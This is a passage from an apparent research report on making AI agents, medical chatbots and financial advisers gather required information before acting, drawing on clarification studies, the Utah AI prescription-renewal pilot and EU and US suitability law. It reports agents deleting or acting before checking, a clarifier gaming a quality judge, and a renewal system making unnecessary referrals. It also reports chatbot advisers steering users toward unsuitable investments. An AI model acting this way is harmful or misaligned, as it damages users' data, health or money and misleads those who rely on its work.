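| The same, then reinforcement learning on answers alone | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
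| … plus the information reward | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| … plus the bonus for when to ask | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| … plus both (CIGAsk) | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

With instructions alone, the model either asked every time or, when it could choose, asked more often about clear queries than about ambiguous ones. The bonus taught it when to ask, and the information reward made its questions more useful. Without the bonus, the model also more often answered its own question or merely restated the query.

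CIGAsk still asks too many questions. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same mix, roughly 60% of the model's questions were about clear queries. The rate of unnecessary questions varies with the underlying model. With the same method, Google's Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and 3.1% of clear ones.

The method also depends on the simulated user. GPT-4o played the user in the main experiment, and a seven-billion-parameter model did nearly as well in that role. With a three-billion-parameter model as the user, the trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous queries. In a check of eight cases, this weaker user's reply matched its assigned intention only once. Real people also misremember and contradict themselves, but none took part in the training or the tests. Each result comes from a single training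 run, and the largest model had nine billion parameters.

### Information gain for agents that use tools

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar reward to agents that change orders and bookings in simulated shops and airlines, rather than only answering queries about a table. They left the agent unchanged and trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, the clarifier, to decide when to ask the user a question.

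The clarifier's reward is the rise in the probability of the user's true goal, written out as text:

Reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)] ÷ length of the goal

Dividing by the goal's length keeps longer goals from producing larger rewards. Asking no question earns zero, so a question that distracts the model can score below zero.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on shop tasks only, and tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

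| Clarifier | Shop tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Questions per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded by a model that judges question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

A judge can evidently rate a question highly even if it doesn't help the agent. On the airline tasks, the agent did worse with the clarifier trained to get high ratings from the judge than with no clarifier.

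The information-gain clarifier raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on the airline tasks but 1.4 on the shop tasks, which is fewer than two tasks out of 115. Better questions could not have helped the Qwen3-8B agent much more, because it solved only 18% of tasks on average even when given the user's full goal from the start.

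The researchers had to make the simulated user strict, because if it revealed the goal in response to any question, the clarifier could earn a high reward with generic questions. Training with a strict simulated user could therefore discourage some broad questions that would work with real colleagues.

The clarifier also runs only after a tool call has returned a result. That is fine for a search or a failed booking, but by then a deletion has already happened. An agent that deletes data would need the clarifier to run before the call, as a precondition gate does.

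### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent can be unsure because the instruction is vague or because the task is hard, but only a vague instruction is a reason to ask the user what they meant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) had agents report these doubts separately. Before each action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one interpretation) to 1 (critical details missing), and how confident it is that the action will help. If it rates incompleteness at 0.5 or higher, it must ask. For "clear out the old staging volume", an agent might be 95% confident that its delete command will work but still rate the request's incompleteness at 0.8, so it would have to ask.

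This method uses instructions instead of training. Matsnev tested it with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail. The table compares it with asking the agent for a single confidence score. The F1 score works like Ask-F1 but counts incomplete requests instead of gaps.

| Tasks | F1 with one score | F1 with two scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping | 0.18 | 0.46 |
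| Household | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The averages combine very different results. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 still asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete requests. DeepSeek-v3.2 asked about 70% of them, but nearly half of its questions were about complete requests. On the household tasks, DeepSeek asked slightly more often with two scores than with one, but its success rate fell from 54.0% to 22.9%.

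The average success rate across all models and tests, including some tests with no missing details, fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. In the failures Matsnev examined, agents spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the action. The agents were also overconfident throughout. Matsnev therefore argues for training models to recognize whether a request is complete, and cites SAGE-Agent, which used reinforcement learning to raise a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy at clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%.

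Two scores are not enough for the staging case. Once the engineer has chosen staging-02 and said to delete the files, the request is complete and the command will work. The agent could correctly report no doubt of either kind and still destroy the billing records. It would need a third score for unchecked facts about the system.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish standards for how their models should behave, which they use in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks the model to "take extra care" with tool calls that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To avoid such misunderstandings, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

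In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects" rather than ask about every gap. The model therefore has to judge which details it may fill in. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the specification.

Anthropic defends reliance on judgement in *Claude's Constitution*, where Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgement "rather than following rigid checklists". The comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because hospitals and airlines require surgeons and pilots, who are also experienced professionals, to use checklists.

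The constitution allows for exceptions, saying that clear rules make the most sense when errors would be very damaging, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Deleting a company's only copy of its billing records meets the first condition. In tests by Lin and colleagues, even recent models often acted before checking, which suggests that it also meets the second.

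Askell and Carlsmith also worry about training models on narrow rules. A model that must always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the user, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the user. This is a reason not to train a rigid intake into the model, but a weaker objection to a gate in the harness, which can enforce the list without changing the model.

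### Whether training could replace required intake

The case for relying on training is that models are improving quickly. On the HiL-Bench leaderboard, the best model now scores about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6. An agent with good judgement could also ask about dangers no list mentions and skip listed items that don't matter.

Newer models do not always score higher. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, while the earlier Opus 4.7 scored 41.7%. The difference could be due to chance, but a company that switched to the newer model could not have assumed it would ask better questions.

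A habit learned in one setting may also fail to appear in another. Anthropic found this with Claude 4, whose safety training consisted overwhelmingly of ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough for chatbots, but it did not reliably produce good behaviour when the model acted as an agent. The transfer between databases and software in HiL-Bench is encouraging, but it is little evidence that the habit would extend to deletions or payments, where the agent may have no sign that anything is missing.

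The information rewards also ignore the stakes. Suppose 2% of staging volumes hold production data, and the frozen copy in CIGAsk assigns that probability. For the other 98%, a reply that there is none raises the probability of the right decision, "delete", only from 0.98 to 1, which earns about 0.006. For the 2%, the reply earns the maximum of 0.6. The average reward is about 0.02 per question, whether a mistake would cost $50 or $50,000. If the training data labelled the 98% as clear cases, the 0.3 penalty for asking would teach the model to skip the question. Developers could add the cost of a mistake to the reward, but they would first have to estimate it.

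Even a much better habit would leave some mistakes for an intake to catch. In the earlier example, a company's agents take 1,000 actions, 20 of which have the wrong target. Suppose the agents' own questions catch some of those 20 first, and an intake costing $5 per action catches 80% of the rest. If a mistake costs $50,000, the intake is worthwhile until the agents catch more than 99.4% of mistakes themselves. If a mistake costs $1,000, that threshold falls to about 69%. These figures are invented, and the intake would catch less if it had the same blind spots as the agent. They suggest that training could make an intake unnecessary for actions where mistakes are moderately costly long before it does so for those where mistakes are most expensive.

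Training can also improve the intake itself. A gate can force an agent to contact the billing team, but it cannot easily make the agent ask a question that gets a useful answer. Rewarding the agent for new information in the reply could teach it to ask "Do you still need the invoices in the folder backup_old?" instead of "Is it all right to proceed?"

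## Intake before medical advice and prescribing

Many people describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they see a doctor, and in Utah an AI system renews prescriptions. Both uses depend on the patient's history: their symptoms, when these began, their other illnesses and the drugs they take. A doctor asks about these things, but a chatbot that answers the first message without asking questions has only what the patient thought to mention.

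### What patients leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

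When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Incomplete accounts contributed to this. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, although the participant had the full description. Some participants also ignored a correct suggestion from the model, so better questions from the model would have fixed only some of the failures. The trial did not measure how much each cause mattered.

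Older benchmarks suggest that models were poor at asking for missing information. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations in which the model started with a few facts and had to get the rest from a simulated patient. Prompting models to ask questions made their answers less accurate. Having them first judge whether they knew enough to answer raised accuracy by about a fifth, but they still did worse than when they were given all the facts at the start. In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), doctors wrote scoring criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and seeking missing context was among the areas where models scored lowest.

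Models have improved since then, but tests of medical advice often leave this skill out. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable answer to 88.0%, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.3% and Grok 4.1 to 74.0%. On the 50 questions that described emergencies, they recommended too low a level of care in 8%, 16% and 22% of answers, respectively. The researchers had removed any question too incomplete to judge, so the chatbots made these errors even when they had enough information. For the same reason, the study could not measure how often they would have noticed a missing symptom.

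### Scripted and free questioning

A developer can give a medical chatbot a fixed script or let it choose its own questions. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 66 invented primary-care cases. Six people without medical training played the patients, and three doctors checked the transcripts against a list of the important facts in each case.

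Four versions of the chatbot used the same model, Qwen3-14B, but differed in their prompt and in whether the model's step-by-step reasoning was switched on. The minimal prompt told the chatbot to interview the patient one question at a time. The detailed prompt told it to explore the main symptom and possible causes, then ask about past illnesses, treatment, family history, smoking and alcohol, in that order. The fifth system was a commercial symptom checker that asks multiple-choice questions along fixed branches.

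The table shows the average share of listed facts that each system asked about.

| Part of the history | Detailed prompt, reasoning | Detailed prompt, no reasoning | Minimal prompt, reasoning | Minimal prompt, no reasoning | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything on the list | 72.3% | 59.8% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 51.1% |
| Main complaint | 79.0% | 77.3% | 69.5% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
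| Past illnesses and current treatment | 93.0% | 36.0% | 53.5% | 45.6% | 94.7% |
| Family history | 98.2% | 7.1% | 58.9% | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| Social history | 45.3% | 12.0% | 19.3% | 21.1% | 11.4% |

The multiple-choice system did worst overall but best on past illnesses and current treatment, which matter most before a prescription. Its fixed script probably explains both this and why it almost never asked about family history.

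The second column suggests that a prompt alone may not be enough to enforce an intake. Without reasoning, the chatbot covered only 36.0% of the facts about past illnesses and 7.1% of those about family history, even though it had instructions to ask about both. It tended to stay on the present complaint, and the software ended each conversation after 15 turns, a limit the chatbot had not been given. A harness could instead keep the interview open until every required item had an answer or an explicit "unknown".

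Even the best version covered less than half of the social history. Its prompt mentioned only smoking and alcohol, while the doctors' list also included facts such as the patient's occupation.

These results favour combining fixed items for the facts every prescription needs with free questions about the complaint. The evidence comes from only one small model and one detailed prompt, and the symptom checker had a different purpose and its own rules for when to stop. The study also did not test whether a fuller history leads to better treatment.

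Zaitseva and colleagues built something close to that mixture. Their chatbot asks patients questions in ordinary language but has to fill in the fields of SAMPLE and two other standard schemes. A second component turns the answers into a medical record. In 100 simulated consultations, the record matched the reference on all three schemes in 87% of cases. The mismatches included 28 medium-severity errors and no high-severity ones. The test shows that a chatbot can follow such schemes, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the schemes improved the history.

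There is less evidence from real clinics. *Safety-First Framework for AI-Enabled Anamnesis in Head and Neck Surgery* (Vaira, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of digital history-taking published up to 2025. Patients generally accepted and completed questionnaires before a visit, but few studies followed patients long enough to show whether their health improved. Systems that also gave patients advice on how urgently they needed care varied widely in accuracy.

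### Leaving the advice to a doctor

One response to that finding is to let an AI system take the patient's history but not give advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using a version of Google's medical system AMIE. The system interviews the patient by text, while a separate component checks its messages for individual medical advice. The system then drafts a summary, possible diagnoses and a plan, which a doctor can edit before any of it reaches the patient.

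The researchers used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. They compared AMIE with a group of primary care doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same ban on advice. Raters who did not know whose work they were judging rated AMIE's histories, summaries and draft plans above those of both groups. The comparison somewhat favors AMIE, because the clinicians were not used to interviewing patients by text or withholding advice.

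A later trial, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026), had AMIE interview 100 real patients before their appointments. Doctors who watched the conversations never had to stop one for safety reasons, and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. The trial had no control group, so it could not establish whether the interview improved patients' outcomes.

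AI can also check a history that a clinician has taken. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians a tool that reads their notes during a visit and warns them of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it.

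The large effect on history-taking suggests that reminders can help even trained staff miss less, as the paper forms for abdominal pain did. But doctors judged the errors from the written notes, so clinicians who had already been asking the right questions would appear to improve if they only started recording the answers. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries.

### What Utah requires before a renewal

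Prescribing goes further than advice because the system's decision sends a drug to the patient. Utah allows the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions with AI under a temporary exemption from state rules. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms. The system may renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The list contains no controlled substances.

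The agreement amounts to a required intake:

| Item | How the system establishes it | What stops or diverts the renewal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's identity | A certified identity-checking service | No verified identity: no renewal |
| Existing prescription | A photo of the label or bottle | Unreadable, or in another name: no renewal |
| Most recent dose | A query to Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs | A newer prescription with a different dose or schedule: a doctor decides |
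| Reason for the drug, benefit, side effects and symptoms | Questions to the patient | Possible complications: a doctor decides |
| Other drugs, supplements and allergies | Questions to the patient | A safety concern: a doctor decides |
| Recent illness and monitoring tests | Questions to the patient | A complex or contradictory case: a doctor decides |

The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any time. Doctors must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. After that, they review only a monthly sample of 5 to 10%.

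The first three rows rely on evidence that the patient cannot easily alter, whereas the medical rows depend mostly on the patient's word. Under the agreement, the system asks whether the patient has completed the appropriate monitoring tests but does not require the results. Drug Topics (2026) published a similar objection, that the AI cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, while a pharmacist can.

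### Whether to require medical records

In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the system should also have to see the patient's electronic health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a record of dispensed drugs has no laboratory results, such as the level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. It also omits most diagnoses, allergies that a doctor recorded after a single dose, and notes from a recent visit at which a doctor may have stopped the drug.

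The office weighed three policies. The strictest would allow a renewal only if the system could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. The most lenient would leave the pilot unchanged. The office recommended the middle policy. It requires the system to recommend one of those two steps, but the patient can decline both, and the system records the reason.

Its main argument was that a strict rule would hold AI to a higher standard than other ways of getting a renewal. Pharmacists in most US states can extend a prescription in an emergency using only the dispensing record, and many telehealth doctors have no earlier records either. A strict rule would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Running out of a needed drug can also harm patients.

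But the office also gave the best reason to doubt the comparison. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and an emergency doctor can examine them, so both have ways to make up for a missing record. Doctronic's system handles long-term illness, where changes in test results over months matter most.

The office expected a strict rule to add little safety because it believed the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But its own proposals called for tests for two drugs on the list. For apixaban, which prevents blood clots, it wanted current laboratory results on file before the system released a renewal. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, it wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. The list also included metformin, a diabetes drug whose safety depends on kidney function.

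These proposals amount to a separate intake for each risky drug. Before each refill of apixaban, the system would ask about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, newly started drugs such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned surgery. A "yes" to any of these questions would send the case to a doctor. The office also proposed that the system stop handling refills of flecainide, the heart-rhythm drug. For the most dangerous drugs, this is simpler than designing a perfect list of questions.

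### How the pilot has gone

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce said in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not show whether the intake would be good enough without the doctor.

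The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers had found possible ways for a hostile user to exploit the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing doctors, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information for the other 9%, or about one in 15 of all requests. A second doctor then reviewed those cases and usually thought the information sufficient. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepted it raises the 91% to 97%.

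The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. Reviewing the approvals again might also have found mistakes. Reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so two doctors could agree that a renewal looked fine without knowing about a bad kidney result. A better test would compare a sample of completed intakes with the patients' full medical records. The state has begun an independent review that could make this comparison.

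The system was also sometimes too cautious. When it referred a case for clinical reasons instead of renewing the prescription, doctors considered the referral unnecessary 31% of the time. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save doctors' time, but the company should first check that the unnecessary referrals share a feature that distinguishes them from the necessary ones.

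Utah has gone beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne, based on photos of the face and structured questions. The AI can prescribe only pre-approved creams and similar products, and only to adults whose acne is not severe. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review those for the next 500 daily, after they are issued. Limiting the treatments limits the harm from a poor intake, since a wrongly prescribed cream is usually easier to correct than a wrongly prescribed blood thinner.

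The legal basis for AI prescribing is unsettled. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive only its own rules.

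### When the answers are false

Online pharmacies in Great Britain used to supply many drugs based on an intake questionnaire, and patients could give whatever answers would get them the drug. In February 2025, the pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, told them that a questionnaire alone is not a safe basis for prescribing certain higher-risk medicines. For weight-loss drugs, the prescriber must independently verify the patient's weight, height or body mass index, for example on a video call or from medical records.

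Unlike a form, a chatbot can ask follow-up questions and detect conflicting answers. But it cannot weigh a patient, and a patient it refuses can start again and give answers more likely to be accepted. The harness should therefore keep earlier attempts and show a doctor any answer that changed after a refusal.

Patients have less reason to lie about a blood-pressure drug than about a weight-loss injection, and Utah's photo and dispensing checks make it hard to invent a prescription. Honest mistakes are the more likely problem in renewals. A patient may not count ibuprofen as a drug, or may remember having a blood test but never have heard the result. To guard against both lies and mistakes, the intake should rely on a record or a measurement wherever a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

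### One renewal with a missing kidney test

Suppose a woman of 82 asks an AI system in Utah to renew her apixaban. She takes 5 mg twice a day for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes, and has six tablets left, enough for three days. The patient is invented, and the intake below combines the items in the agreement with those the office later proposed:

| Item | Value | Source |
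| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and age | Confirmed, 82 | Identity-checking service |
| Drug and dose | Apixaban, 5 mg twice a day | Photo of the label, matching the dispensing record |
| Reason for the drug | Atrial fibrillation | Patient |
| Bleeding or signs of a bleed in the brain | None | Patient |
| New drugs, including painkillers | None | Patient and dispensing record |
| Recent or planned surgery | None | Patient |
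| Allergies | None known | Patient |
| Weight | 71 kg | Patient |
| Latest creatinine | Unknown | No laboratory record found; patient recalls a test "last year" |

Every answer so far favours renewal, but the right dose depends on the missing creatinine test. The US prescribing information for apixaban halves the dose in atrial fibrillation for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg per decilitre. This patient meets the age condition and says she weighs more than 60 kg. She should therefore stay on 5 mg if her creatinine is 1.1, but take 2.5 mg if it is 1.7. If the system renews the old dose and her kidneys have deteriorated, she faces a higher risk of serious bleeding.

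For a 70-year-old woman of the same weight, no creatinine result could bring the count to two, so the test could not change the dose under this rule. The office's proposal would still require the test. That may be unnecessary in some cases, but severe kidney disease would give a doctor reason to review the prescription at any age.

Her weight also needs checking. If it has fallen to 59 kg since she was last weighed, she already meets two conditions and should take the lower dose whatever the test result.

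A system that asked only whether she had completed her monitoring tests could count "last year" as a yes and recommend renewal. A gate that requires the test result prevents this error. But refusing the renewal outright would also be dangerous, because stopping apixaban suddenly raises the risk of stroke. The gate should block automatic renewal and send the record to a doctor the same day, with the number of tablets left at the top and the creatinine row marked as unresolved.

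Meanwhile, the system can ask which clinic did last year's test, request the result and offer her an appointment for a new one. The doctor may decide a few more days on the present dose are safer than a gap in treatment. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency supply of a drug the patient is using and the pharmacy has on file.

Suppose the new test comes back at 1.7 and a nurse confirms the weight. The intake is complete, but the system still cannot renew the prescription, because the right dose differs from the old one and the agreement does not let the system change doses. The doctor prescribes 2.5 mg, and the next renewal starts from that prescription.

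## Intake before financial advice and transactions

EU law forbids an investment adviser's firm to recommend anything to a client if it lacks the required facts about them, whereas a doctor who gets the apixaban record can decide to prescribe for a few more days without the missing test. Finance is thus a long-standing example of required intake. It also has a weaker version, in which the firm only has to give a warning.

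### The suitability test: no facts, no recommendation

Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, sets a suitability test for firms that give investment advice or manage a client's portfolio. The firm must find out what the client knows about the type of product, what losses they can bear, and what they want to achieve, including how much risk they will accept.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) breaks these subjects into specific items. The client's financial situation includes, where relevant, regular income, assets and regular financial commitments. The client's objectives include the purpose of the investment and how long they want to hold it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1253* (2021) added sustainability preferences.

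Under Article 54(8) of the 2016 regulation, a firm that does not obtain the required information "shall not recommend" any investment to the client. ESMA gave the same answer when firms asked about clients who won't fully disclose their finances, in guidance reproduced by Better Regulation. However, the firm decides how much information to collect based on the service it provides.

Several other provisions deal with problems that also arise with agents:

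- The firm has to look for obvious inaccuracies. It may rely on the client's answers unless it knows, or ought to know, that they are clearly outdated, wrong or incomplete.
- Before advising a client to switch investments, the firm has to collect information on both the old and the new ones and be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs.
- If software gives the advice or decides on the trade, the firm remains fully responsible for the assessment.

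The last provision means that a firm whose agent skips a question can't blame the model.

### The appropriateness test: a warning is enough

When a client chooses an investment without advice, the firm usually applies an appropriateness test instead. According to ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on appropriateness* (2019), the firm only has to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, not about their debts or plans.

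If the product seems inappropriate, or the client doesn't answer, the firm has to warn the client, and it can use a standard text. The client can then ask to go ahead anyway, and the firm can accept. The firm must keep a record of the warning, the request and its decision.

A firm that only carries out orders may skip even this test for simple products such as listed shares, ordinary bonds and most standard retail funds, as long as the client took the initiative and the firm has told them that it won't assess whether the product is appropriate. Lawyers call this execution-only service.

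| Rule | When it applies | What the firm must ask about | If the client doesn't answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU suitability | Advice and portfolio management | Knowledge, finances and objectives | No recommendation |
| EU appropriateness | Most other services | Knowledge and experience | Warning, after which the client may proceed |
| EU execution-only | Simple products that the client asks for | Nothing | The order goes ahead |
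| US Regulation Best Interest | Recommendations to retail customers | The customer's investment profile | Depends on whether the firm knows enough without the answer |

The suitability test works like a precondition gate, while the appropriateness warning is closer to an approval prompt. The difference partly reflects who chose the product. A firm is responsible for what it recommends, but a client who picks a listed share may reasonably object to questions about their mortgage.

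### The American rules

In the US, *2111. Suitability*, a rule from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, has a longer list than the EU's. It includes the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, risk tolerance and liquidity needs, meaning how quickly the customer may have to turn the investment into cash. A broker may leave out an item only with a documented reason to believe it is irrelevant to that customer.

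The American approach to missing answers is more flexible. FINRA's guidance on the rule forbids brokers to make assumptions about anything a customer declines to disclose, but a broker who knows enough from the customer's other answers may still make a recommendation. For example, someone who refuses to list investments held elsewhere could still get a recommendation for a fund that would suit them whatever those investments were. This avoids turning people away over a fact that wouldn't change the advice, but it leaves the broker, who may earn a commission, to judge whether the fact matters.

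Rule 2111 also limits repeated trading, because a series of trades can be excessive even if each one is suitable by itself. An agent that trades all day would need a similar limit, because an intake before each trade would not reveal the total cost of trading.

Since June 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied to recommendations covered by the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Regulation Best Interest. That regulation requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade or strategy (eCFR, *§ 240.15l-1 Regulation best interest*). Its care obligation, reproduced on FindLaw, requires the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation serves the particular customer, given the customer's investment profile.

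The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on these duties also covers investment advisers. A law firm's summary of it, *Care Obligations of Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers*, says that firms without sufficient information should generally decline to advise until they get it. In practice this comes close to the EU's ban, but each advisory firm decides what is sufficient.

### A reform that failed in November 2026

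The EU nearly changed its tests this year, and Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreed text, describes three relevant changes. Advisers would have had to consider, where possible, whether a client's investments were sufficiently diversified. They would have been allowed to recommend simple, cheap and well-diversified products without fully assessing the client's knowledge or existing portfolio. After a failed or missing appropriateness test, a firm would have been allowed to proceed only if the client expressly asked it to.

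The second change would have created a short intake for products that can do less harm. The third would have made it slightly harder to ignore a warning.

On 12 November, the European Parliament rejected the directive in a vote that had been expected to be a formality. The margin was 15 votes, according to Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement by one of Parliament's political groups. *Kapitalmärkte*, a report by the German news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, attributes the result to members who saw too much bureaucracy and too little protection. Parliament did adopt a separate regulation on the information sheets that accompany investment products. The rejected directive is now with the Council, which represents the member states, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026) from the EPRS, Parliament's research service. The existing tests remain in force for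 now.

### Whether the answers shape the portfolio

A law can require firms to collect facts about clients, but clients benefit only if those facts affect the advice. The best-known evidence on whether they do comes from Canada, where advisers record each client's risk tolerance, time horizon, income and other details on a "know your client" form. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2017) compared these details with clients' portfolios.

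Clients who reported a higher tolerance for risk held more in shares, but all the recorded client characteristics together explained only about 12% of the variation in how much clients held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to about 30%. The adviser's own portfolio was a good predictor of the client's, even after accounting for the client's characteristics.

Some of this could be because people choose advisers who think as they do. Forms also omit facts that might justify different portfolios. Still, the results suggest that many advisers complete the intake and then recommend what they would have recommended without it.

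Despite the weak link, a short question about risk can be informative, especially if it concerns the decision at hand. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey in which about 22,000 Germans rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The answers predicted behaviour such as smoking, self-employment and owning shares. In a separate experiment, they also predicted choices between a lottery and a certain payment. A question about risk in financial matters predicted share ownership better than the general question did.

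Testing whether an agent uses the intake answers is easier than testing whether a human adviser does. A firm can take a completed intake, change only the client's investment horizon from 20 years to eight months, and run the agent again. If the recommendation stays the same across many such pairs, the agent is probably ignoring the horizon.

Clients can also give false answers to get the product they want. US brokers must collect facts about a customer before approving an account for options, contracts that can quickly lose all their value. In a 2021 settlement with the broker Robinhood, FINRA found that the company's automated approval system had often accepted inconsistent or illogical answers. It had approved customers under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience trading options, although nobody under 18 could open an account. A simple rule comparing age with years of experience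 would have caught these answers, though the case doesn't show how many customers lie.

### Language models as advisers

A conversation might produce better answers than a form, because an adviser can follow up on a vague reply. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*. They cite research in which conversations captured more varied and specific preferences than questionnaires did, but argue that asking people directly what they prefer isn't enough in finance, because someone who has never invested may not know.

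In a laboratory study with 64 participants, language models often matched human advisers at eliciting preferences. They had more trouble when a participant's needs conflicted, for example when someone wanted high growth but couldn't accept losses. When a model misunderstood a participant's preferences, its advice had little effect or steered the participant towards unsuitable investments.

The participants were poor judges of advice quality. They reported trusting a model with an extroverted personality more, and being more satisfied with it, even though it gave worse advice. A firm that chooses an AI adviser by customer ratings could therefore pick the worse one.

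This was a small laboratory study, and the models it used are now several generations old. Newer models may handle conflicting needs better. But the problem is old, and FINRA already tells firms in its guidance to clarify the customer's intent when investment objectives appear inconsistent. An AI adviser's intake could include a separate item recording the conflict, the client's explanation, and which goal takes priority.

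### Agents that trade and pay

The suitability test protects the clients of investment firms, but it may not protect someone who tells a general-purpose agent to manage their money through an ordinary brokerage account. The agent might choose the fund, and the broker would receive only an order. A broker that treated the order as the client's own initiative could carry it out without any test. Whether the agent's developer would then count as giving investment advice, and so need a licence, depends on the service and the country.

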